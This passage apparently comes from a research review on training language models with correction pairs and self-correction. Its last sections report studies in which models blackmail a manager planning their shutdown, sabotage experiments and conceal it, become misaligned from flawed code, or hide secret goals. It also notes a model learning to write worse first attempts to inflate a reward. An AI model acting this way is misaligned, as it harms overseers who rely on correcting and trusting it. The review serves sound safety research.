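CLAIR differs from judged data in both the source of the chosen answer and how closely that answer resembles the rejected one. In BMC, a method from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4 edits the rejected answer toward the existing chosen answer, and the edited version becomes the new chosen answer. Jiang and colleagues also tested changing the loss to give extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two answers.

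The table gives Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on question answering and mathematics, and Llama-3-8B's win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model. Only the AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length.

| Training | Questions | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
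| DPO on the edited pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Edited pairs and token weights | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 18.1 |

With ordinary DPO, the model trained on edited pairs did better than the one trained on the original pairs on three of the four measures. The exception, Arena-Hard, may reflect length, because the model trained on edited pairs wrote answers about a quarter shorter there. For question answering and mathematics, the rejected answers came from the model being trained, as in most correction pairs, and the chosen answers in the original pairs were already the reference solutions. The improvement on these tasks therefore cannot come from access to better solutions, though GPT-4's wording may have helped.

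The choice of editing model mattered less than the instructions it received. Replacing GPT-4 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct lowered the full method's AlpacaEval score from 22.4 to 21.8. Withholding the good answer from GPT-4 lowered it to 19.8, and having GPT-4 make the good answer worse instead of improving the bad one lowered it to 18.9.

The token weights increase the influence of unlikely tokens, whereas some other methods protect a model from such tokens during SFT. A token that differs between the answers gets the weight 1 + min(1/p, δ), where p is its current probability and δ is a cap. With the cap at about 3, which worked best, an edited token with a probability of 0.01 counts four times as much as an unchanged token, and one with a probability of 0.9 counts about twice as much. This was safe in these experiments, where both answers had much in common, but scores fell with higher caps.

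### Answers from outside the model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' off-policy dataset was at a disadvantage both because its text was unfamiliar and because most of its answers came from weaker models. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested outside answers from a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They collected five answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as the pair for DPO.

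To measure how natural an answer is to the policy, they used a *consistency weight*:

weight = exp(average of log [p(token) / Σ p(v)²])

The average runs over the answer's tokens, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary at each position. That sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy, so the policy's own answers score close to 1. The formula adjusts for how certain the policy was. A token with a probability of 0.1 gets a ratio of 1 if nine other tokens are equally likely, but only 0.12 if one other token has the remaining 0.9.

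These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, on the UltraFeedback prompts:

| Source of the answers | Reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma's rewrites of Qwen's answers | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen's first four tokens, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

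Qwen's answers had higher rewards than Gemma's own, but training Gemma on them gave a worse model. After Gemma rewrote them, they worked about as well as its own. The best data came from InCo-DPO, in which the stronger model writes only the first few tokens and the policy completes the answer. The order was the same for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 46.9 on AlpacaEval when trained on Qwen's answers, 48.1 on its own and 50.6 on InCo-DPO's. Part of InCo-DPO's lead may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for its best settings but took the settings for on-policy data from earlier work.

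A correction can change an answer just as early, but with this method the policy writes everything after the opening. An editor correcting a finished answer usually makes changes throughout it, and the consistency weight can hide those changes, as the average NLL does. If one other token has all the remaining probability at every position, the earlier 200-token answer has a weight of 0.87, only slightly below that of the continued answers.

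Higher rewards do not always mean better answers. One prompt was a request for an event in which "you" had a positive impact on someone's life. Gemma's own response, that it was a language model without personal experiences, received a reward of 0.08. When it had to continue from Qwen's opening, "A few years ago", it generated a fictional story about volunteering as a tutor, and the reward rose to 0.23.

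In the variant closest to correction data, the chosen answer always came from the stronger model and the rejected one from the policy. The team kept only pairs in which the stronger model's answer had the higher reward. Training on these pairs gave worse results than training on purely on-policy data. The team suggests that always rejecting the policy's answer adds noise because some of those answers are good, but the filter should have removed pairs in which the policy's answer was better. It seems at least as likely that the policy learned a shortcut, since the stronger model's style distinguishes the better answer in every pair.

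### When the model is weaker than its data

Outside answers did better in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, which used Mistral-7B after a light round of SFT. They suggest that models with little post-training suffer less from unfamiliar text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this pattern over two rounds of DPO in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. In each round they used either the existing answers in UltraFeedback, which they call static data, or new samples from the current model. The same preference model ranked both kinds. The table shows changes in length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate.

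| | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static data | +3.1 | +12.7 | +0.2 |
| On-policy data | +9.5 | +5.6 | −1.6 |
| Second round on static data | +0.1 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Second round on on-policy data | +12.8 | +12.5 | −1.1 |

In the first round, on-policy data (the model's own answers) was three times as effective as static data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. Both second rounds in the table follow a first round on static data, and in its second round Zephyr too gained more from its own answers than from static data. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs good answers close to its own best.

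Training Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the static data, raised its win rate by 5.4 points in the first round and by 8.6 points when it followed a round on static data. Like Zephyr's own samples, these answers helped more after the static round, even though they came from another model. Whether data is on-policy therefore does not fully determine how useful it is.

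Sun and colleagues choose between static data and the policy's own answers by comparing samples from each on the same prompts and training on the source that the preference model favours more often. The policy's answers won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, so the rule correctly selected the policy's answers for Llama-3 and static data for the other two in the first round. The rule is not fully reliable. After Zephyr's first round on its own samples, its answers won 58% of comparisons, but it still gained more from static data (8.5 points against 5.5). With a different preference loss, Llama-3's win rate fell to 12.7% after a round on static data followed by a round on its own answers, although this order had worked well with DPO.

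The InCo-DPO results are also evidence against the rule. Qwen's answers had higher average rewards than those of Llama-3 and Gemma, so a comparison by quality would probably have favoured Qwen's answers. Yet Llama-3 and Gemma both learned more from their own. A developer who compares only quality cannot detect when a stronger editor's answers are too unfamiliar to the model being trained.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) found in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that the strength of the KL constraint also matters. They trained 225 models with each of four methods, including DPO. Most methods did best when trained on outside answers if those came from a stronger model, and on the policy's own samples if the dataset was weaker. Their own method, which learns from the reward of each answer separately, did better with the policy's samples at β = 0.1, but its highest scores overall came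 from outside answers at β = 0.003. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a low β left DPO more room to learn long, unlikely corrections. However, Matrenok and colleagues warn that such a weak constraint may give unstable results when developers train one model for many tasks.

### Pairs in which both answers are weak

A corrected answer may still be mediocre if the editor is a small model or fixed only one of several faults. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) argues that pairing such an answer with the original can be useful anyway, because in preference training a model learns from the difference, or delta, between the two answers.

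They demonstrated this with the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. They then trained it on answers with only two or three:

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the number of headings in the answers. DPO pushed it in the direction of the difference between the two answers and far beyond both, until the model made nearly every word a heading. The same mechanism could let a model improve beyond its corrections, or make it exaggerate an editor's habits. For example, if every edit adds one caveat, a model trained with DPO may add many more.

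The same approach also improved general ability. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model built on Llama, to prefer answers from Qwen2.5-3B over answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The better of these small models scored about the same as Tülu on 11 benchmarks, yet the training raised Tülu's average from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu's developers had reached 63.0 using data from much stronger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Tülu's average still rose by 2.1 points when the preferred answers came from the 1.5B model, which scored 11.4 points below Tülu.

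A proof for a simple classifier shows how this is possible. Two weak teachers each give labels that point partly toward the truth and partly in wrong directions. Subtracting the worse teacher's signal from the better one's leaves a component that points toward the truth. Training helps if this component outweighs any leftover error that reinforces the student's own mistakes. With many independent dimensions, random errors rarely line up with those mistakes. An editor's errors may not be random, though. If the policy is already too wordy and the editor always adds words, training on the difference reinforces the wordiness.

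Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. Results improved as the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, and the likelihood of both answers fell during training. They suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own. A correction pair avoids this problem when the original comes from the policy. But a light edit may improve the answer by much less than 0.55 points, and editors who are told to change little will produce many such pairs.

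### Where the results agree and conflict

The experiments broadly suggest that most differences between the two answers in a pair should be improvements. Revisions worked better than fresh answers by the same author, and edits toward a good answer mostly worked better than the good answer itself. Both results favour correction pairs over other pairs that involve an outside author. They don't show that the smallest edits are best, since the successful revisions were extensive and the gains in the Qwen experiment grew with the difference in quality.

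The studies also agree that weaker models have more to gain from outside answers. But the evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because Zephyr and the lightly trained Mistral model are closely related versions of the same base model. Phi-2 hardly improved with either source of answers.

The studies conflict over how good the chosen answer must be. *What Matters in Data for DPO? (2025)* reports that the quality of the chosen answer mostly determines the result, that the rejected answer matters much less, and that contrast helps mainly by improving the chosen answer. In the Qwen experiment, better chosen answers stopped helping much once they reached the level of the model being trained. The quality of the chosen answers also can't easily explain the CLAIR comparison, since GPT-4-turbo wrote them in both the best dataset and the one that harmed the model. Quality may matter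 most when the chosen answers are below the trained model's own level, where Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains.

The comparisons also conflict over whether corrected answers beat the policy's own best samples. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that fresh sampling helps most when the best answers are ones the reference model rarely gives, which is often true of corrections. Three of the teams trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and on AlpacaEval, training on its own ranked answers worked better than training on GPT-4-turbo's revisions, Qwen's answers or the static UltraFeedback data. The revisions did best only on MixEval-Hard, whose questions have known answers. A developer correcting factual mistakes may therefore have more reason to use an outside editor than one who wants answers that a judge will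 like.

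## Training a model to repair errors

Developers can also train a model on whole correction pairs, with the original answer as part of the input and the corrected answer as the target. The model then learns to repair an answer instead of learning to give a better one straight away. In use, it usually has to repair its own first attempt, often with no indication of whether that attempt is wrong, so it must determine whether a change is needed and then make the right one.

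Training changes which mistakes a model makes, so a fixed set of original and corrected answers may cover fewer of them over time. Suppose the original answers often contained arithmetic errors. After training, the model may calculate correctly but misread more questions, and the set has no examples of repairing that mistake.

### How mistakes compound in imitation learning

Robotics researchers studied this problem before it arose in language models. In *imitation learning*, a learner copies an expert's actions, such as steering a car. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that departs from the expert with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters. Over a task of T steps, the extra loss from its mistakes can reach T²ε. The loss can grow with the square of T because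 a mistake at any of the T steps can take the learner into a situation that the expert never demonstrated, where it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the task.

In one cited case, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time with the correct previous item to work from, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 such predictions. When it has to continue from its own predictions, the formula for this case gives an average of about 4.7 mistakes over the same length.

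Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner actually reaches:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record what the expert would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. Add these records to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

With enough rounds, the bound on the extra cost falls to roughly uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on the collected situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

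When developers collect corrections only from the initial model, they are in effect doing step 2 once. DAgger's guarantee depends on repeating that step as the learner changes.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same analysis to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Asking an expert for one action at each of the agent's steps is awkward because the expert's separate answers don't form a single piece of work. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) instead has the student model start a programming task, then hands the task to an expert model at a random point. The expert continues from the student's work, including its mistakes, without being told that another model did it.

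### Pairing wrong answers with right ones

Kumar and colleagues established the problem for language models in an experiment where a model got better at correcting old attempts and worse at correcting its own new ones. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt mathematics problems twice and built two kinds of training data from the results. One method, STaR, keeps the cases in which the model corrected a wrong first attempt on its second try. The other, Pair-SFT, matches wrong answers with right answers to the same problem.

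The right answer in a Pair-SFT example is therefore not an edit of the wrong one and may solve the problem in a different way, so the model can learn to produce it without using the first attempt. The team also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers unchanged.

The table gives percentages of 500 test problems. SCoRe, in the last row, is the team's own method.

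| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, a second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After Pair-SFT, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a 13.0-point improvement. Of that improvement, 12.2 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 0.8 came from fixing more wrong answers. Although the training data contained only repairs, the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. When right-to-right pairs were added to the data, the model stopped fixing or spoiling any answers, so the second attempt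 no longer improved accuracy.

A second set of experiments, on programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro, shows how testing on a fixed set of errors can mislead. Pair-SFT raised the model's success at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. SCoRe reached 60.6%, so the two methods look about equal on this test. On a different benchmark, where each model had to correct its own programs, the second attempt scored 3.0 points higher than the first before training, 1.8 points lower after Pair-SFT and 12.2 points higher after SCoRe.

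Besides the mismatch in errors, Kumar and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models often changed nothing between attempts, which they call *behaviour collapse*. A model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to improve its first attempt or by learning to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Only the first strategy helps when the model's first attempt at a new problem is wrong. Training on fresh data from the current model doesn't remove the second strategy. When the team used ordinary reinforcement learning to train only the second attempt, both attempts became more accurate, but the difference in accuracy between them did not grow.

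### Rewarding improvement between attempts

SCoRe trains on the model's current attempts, which deals with the mismatch, and has two stages to prevent the collapse. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a right second attempt, while a strong KL penalty holds its first attempt close to the original model's. The only way to earn more is then to make the second attempt better than the first. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second gets a bonus:

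bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

For example, let a right answer have a reward of 1, a wrong answer a reward of 0, and α a value of 2. The second attempt then gets 3 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

On mathematics, the accuracy gain from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 when the team skipped the first stage, and to 2.6 when they left out the bonus. When they trained on single attempts only, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Even with the full SCoRe method, most of the change from the untrained model came from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems where the second attempt made a right answer wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share where it fixed a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points, although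 there were fewer wrong answers left to fix. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first attempts, compared with about 10% before training.

The remedy does not carry over directly to very small models. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran SCoRe's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the reward collapsed to zero. Of this model's wrong second attempts, 93% were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini. The researchers suspect that the penalty on changing the first attempt therefore also kept the second from changing. After they fine-tuned the model to make its two attempts differ, the first stage no longer collapsed.

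Their own method, CoCoS, drops that penalty and changes the reward to r₂ − r₁ + 0.5 × r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of a program's tests that the first and second attempts pass. When they left out the last term, the model learned to write worse first attempts, which made the improvement look larger. The full formula still gives a higher reward for failing and then succeeding (1) than for succeeding twice (0.5), but in practice first attempts were right 45.0% of the time, compared with 44.2% after SFT on one-attempt and two-attempt examples.

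CoCoS fixed 11.0% of the programs and spoiled 1.8%, for a gain of 9.2 points. A separate correction model trained with SFT fixed slightly more, 11.2%, but spoiled 6.2%. As in the mathematics experiment, the methods differed more in how often they spoiled correct answers than in how often they fixed wrong ones.

### Minimal repairs to damaged programs

The right edit is easier to define when someone has put the mistake there deliberately. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took working programs and inserted small bugs, such as a reversed comparison. The smallest repair is then to undo the damage. They wanted models to fix the bug without rewriting the code around it, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,141 damaged programs in four ways:

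- **SFT** trained it on the undamaged programs.
- **Rejection-sampled SFT** had the model attempt each repair eight times, and trained it on up to three successful attempts with the smallest edits.
- **DPO** used the successful attempt with the smallest edit as the chosen answer and the one with the largest as the rejected answer.
- **Reinforcement learning** sampled 16 repairs per program and rewarded those that passed the tests, with a deduction for unnecessary edits.

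The researchers tested each model on the kinds of bug from training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping "min" with "max" or "break" with "continue". Excess editing is the share of tokens that a successful repair changed, minus the share that the smallest repair would change. The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Trained kinds fixed | New kinds fixed | Excess editing, new kinds | General programming |
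|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled SFT | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

SFT on the undamaged programs gave by far the best result on familiar bugs and by far the worst on new ones. The model had learned to undo a particular list of changes. Its edits were small on both kinds of bug, but the measure of edit size includes only successful repairs, so it leaves out more than half of the attempts on new bugs.

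The two kinds of SFT used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data, but their scores on new bugs differed by 32 points. The loss function alone therefore can't explain the failure. Rejection-sampled SFT used repairs the model had written itself and included several solutions to some problems, and either difference could have helped. Rejection-sampled SFT still lowered the model's general programming score by 6.9 points, while reinforcement learning did not lower it.

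On new bugs, DPO repaired only two more programs out of 400 than reinforcement learning did, and its successful repairs contained nearly twice as much unnecessary editing. Reinforcement learning still made smaller edits when the team cut its samples to eight per program, the same as the other methods. However, it also used a tenth of the learning rate, and the team did not search thoroughly for the best settings, so some of SFT's damage may come from training too aggressively.

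In a rerun with exactly one bug per program, the untrained model fixed 74.5% of programs from another benchmark, the model trained with reinforcement learning fixed 75.3%, and the one trained with rejection-sampled SFT fixed 75.8%. The rate fell to 64.0% with DPO and 39.0% with SFT. Reinforcement learning hardly changed how many bugs the model could fix, but it cut excess editing from 0.089 to 0.024. It also made edits smaller on real bugs in Java, a language absent from the training data, while the share of bugs fixed went from 7.4% to 7.0%.

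### Correction training that transferred

SFT on corrections can also transfer widely. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models notice an error in their own answer as readily as in someone else's. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the part of the answer that the model appeared to have written already, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

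The measure is 0% if the model does equally well in both cases and 100% if the model never recovers from its own errors. The average over 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 samples of reasoning written by reasoning models, which often stop and reconsider. More than 98% of the samples came from non-mathematical sources, but all the tests were on arithmetic or mathematics. The average blind spot fell from 0.90 to 0.22.

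That does not mean uncorrected errors fell by 76%. On grade-school problems, the blind spot fell from 0.97 to 0.35, but the trained model reached the right answer only 36% of the time when the error was in its own text. This was still an improvement, since a blind spot of 0.97 means the untrained model recovered at most 3% of the time.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, without any training. The models could evidently repair many of these errors when prompted to reconsider. Training probably taught Llama more about when to reconsider than about how to find the right answer, which would explain why reasoning about other subjects helped with mathematics.

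Tsui's figures come from errors that he inserted or took from other models' solutions. When he showed models their own uncorrected errors and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to catch the rest, or may have missed them for another reason. So the 76% reduction does not predict how many of its own mistakes a trained model will repair.

### More attempts at the same success rate

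In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how often models tried to correct themselves separately from how often they succeeded. They pushed models off topic by adding a fixed signal to the models' internal activity during writing, and counted how often a model stopped, acknowledged the mistake and started again. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples in which an answer goes off topic and corrects itself. They computed the loss only on the correction, so that the model would not learn to go off topic.

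The model restarted more often when the training data contained more such examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. Total successes rose only because the model made more attempts.

The model may have learned the wording of a correction without learning how to make one. Or the interfering signal may have limited the model's success, since it stayed on during the correction. A test on the larger Llama-3.3-70B supports the second explanation. When the researchers gave that model the beginning of an off-topic answer with the signal off, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half with the signal on. They caution that they tried only one training recipe.

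Noticing more errors does not guarantee better answers either. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares a form of DPO with two earlier SFT-based methods, all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The DPO version trains the model to prefer, after a wrong step, a continuation that flags and fixes the error over one that carries on from it. The SFT-based models flagged 50% and 55% of their wrong steps, and the DPO-trained models only 33% and 36%. Yet the SFT-based models scored 48.5% and 48.7% on a mathematics test, below the original model's 50.4%, while the DPO-trained models scored 51.0% and 51.7%. The flagging rate does not count false alarms, so a model that flagged nearly every step would score well on it.

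Training on artificial errors also transfers poorly to real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted mistakes into reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and models that caught their own error often repeated it in the correction. Models were worse at correcting their own errors than artificial ones, even when the artificial errors covered their own well, so training on a wider range of artificial errors may not be enough.

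Training a model on corrections to its own errors may not help it recover from more of them. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a small pilot in which GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, marked mistakes in reasoning by Qwen3 models of four and eight billion parameters. A teacher that had seen the solution wrote corrections, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Training on more corrections lowered a model's NLL on held-out corrections, but it did not reliably increase the number of errors the model recovered from, and it sometimes reduced accuracy on other problems. The model had not written these corrections unaided, and training it to produce them after a mistake may do harm that Intervention Training avoids by removing the wrong step.

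### What could reconcile the results

Whether the model already had the skill may explain much of the disagreement. In Tsui's experiment, a single word was enough to start many repairs, so the training only had to supply a habit, which can carry over between subjects. The program repairs that transferred also fit this explanation, because the model could already fix most of the bugs and had to learn restraint. If a model does not know the right answer, training on more examples of correcting would lead it to attempt more corrections, but few of the extra attempts would succeed.

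The tests also differ in whether every item contains an error. Every program in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues had a bug, and every answer in Tsui's main tests had an error, so these tests don't penalise a model for changing good work. In the experiments on second attempts, about half of the first attempts were already right, and unnecessary changes cancelled much of the benefit.

Suppose a model fixes 20% of its wrong answers when it revises and spoils 10% of its right ones. If 60 of its 100 first attempts are right, it fixes 8 and spoils 6, for a gain of 2. If a better model with the same rates gets 80 right, it fixes 4 and spoils 8, for a loss of 4. Training that improves first attempts can therefore make revision harmful even if these rates stay the same. A test made up only of wrong answers would not show this, because both models would fix 20% of them and revision would appear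 equally useful for both.

The source of the practice errors also matters, but it isn't the only factor. Reasoning models probably made and corrected the mistakes in Tsui's training data during their own work, which may make those corrections easier to learn from than repairs to inserted errors. Tsui did not compare the two kinds of data, so this is a guess. The pilot with Qwen3 shows that a model's own errors can still make poor practice if the corrections come from a teacher that knows the solution.

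## Correcting unwanted behaviour without fixing only the test cases

A model can learn every correction in its training data and still misbehave in situations the data doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues encountered this problem while fixing a failure in Claude Sonnet 4. They used staged tests in which Claude worked as an autonomous agent and could reach its goal by unethical means. In the blackmail test, Claude read company emails and learned that a manager named Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It sometimes threatened to expose him. The average rate of misbehaviour across this test and two others, which tested for sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, was 22%.

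### Training on copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude on about 10,000 transcripts of similar invented scenarios, keeping only those in which it had not taken the unethical option. This reduced the rate of unethical choices only to 15%.

The AI in the transcripts often did the right thing without giving much of a reason. In one, an AI that inspects fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system, but most of its reasoning is about vessel safety and repair times. The researchers therefore generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training. Claude discussed its ethical obligations more in the new transcripts. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

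This success was misleading, because training on such scenarios did not improve results on the separate audits. Similarly, among the released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on these scenarios and had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from the training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

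In the alternative dataset, the user has the dilemma, Claude only gives advice, and nobody threatens to shut Claude down. A typical user is a security architect for a power grid who wants to let automated defences act without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the staged tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of copied scenarios, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment.

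| Training data | Misbehaviour in staged tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Copied scenarios, good actions | 15% |
| Copied scenarios, good actions and reasons | 3% |
| The same with more data | 1% |
| Advice, first drafts | 19% |
| Advice, rewritten answers | 1% |

Training on the unusual prompts with first-draft answers barely changed the rate of unwanted behaviour. Nearly all of the improvement came from the last step, in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, the document about its intended character. Leaving out an earlier step that polished the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

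Claude wrote the first drafts of these answers under instructions to follow the constitution, and nobody had found misbehaviour in them, so the rewrites are not quite corrections in the usual sense. The experiment shows the value of improving acceptable answers, but not that editing real cases of blackmail would have worked as well.

### A clean score on the old test

The original blackmail scenario is now a poor guide to other failures. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful actions in 48 runs of the published blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from four companies. The paper suggests that developers' training now covers scenarios this well known.

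Models still fail in new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put each model in charge of an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory after managers had dismissed its objections to the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 but told the team each time. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would cause trouble, partly by trying them on particular models, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. They also don't show that the training against blackmail failed, because interfering with an experiment is a different behaviour.

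Good training data can also hide unwanted behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% programs with undisclosed security flaws and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Training on such programs alone makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. With the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were harmful, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the flawed programs.

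Training on the helpful conversations afterwards, as a repair, worked better. After 10,000 of them, the model gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. Harmful answers were still about ten times as common with the Python format, but made up only 0.41% of answers.

### Documents about the rules

If reasons matter more than examples of good behaviour, a developer might teach principles directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In their best experiment of this kind, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

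In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such teaching is. They invented a trading company whose dispatcher chooses a ship for each voyage. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that dispatchers should follow, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

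Replacing just 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before. Correction data could do similar damage if a few edits teach the wrong behaviour, for example by making answers more agreeable but less accurate.

The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The model learned those five completely with or without the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a smaller Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

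These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's. The charter was fictional, so the models had to learn it from nothing, whereas Claude already knew a great deal about honesty and blackmail. Baines and colleagues also worked from public descriptions of the method, which may differ from what the companies do. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows a further risk. Documents can link two behaviours to one character, so that later fine-tuning on the first also brings out the second.

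### Confessing mistakes the model would not make

Research on honesty has tested transfer to situations even less like the training data. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In each dialogue, the model answered a school-level question, and when the user asked whether the answer was correct, it told the truth. Half of the answers were wrong.

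The researchers tested the model on long tasks in which it had a secret goal and orders to hide it. In one task, the model played a tutor trying to obtain the user's email address. When asked directly whether it had such a goal, the model denied it before training but nearly always admitted it afterwards. The trained model almost never confessed to a goal it didn't have.

The training also taught the model to give wrong answers, which it did for 39% of new questions of the same kind. To prevent this, the team tried leaving the wrong answer out of the loss and training only on the confession, but the model's honesty about secret goals then largely disappeared.

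In spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried another remedy, having the model confess its own mistakes. They asked GPT-4.1 each question ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. One version of the training data used wrong answers the model had given, and the other used wrong answers it never gave. Both versions used the same questions and form of confession, so the experiment varied the source of the error, not the source of the correction.

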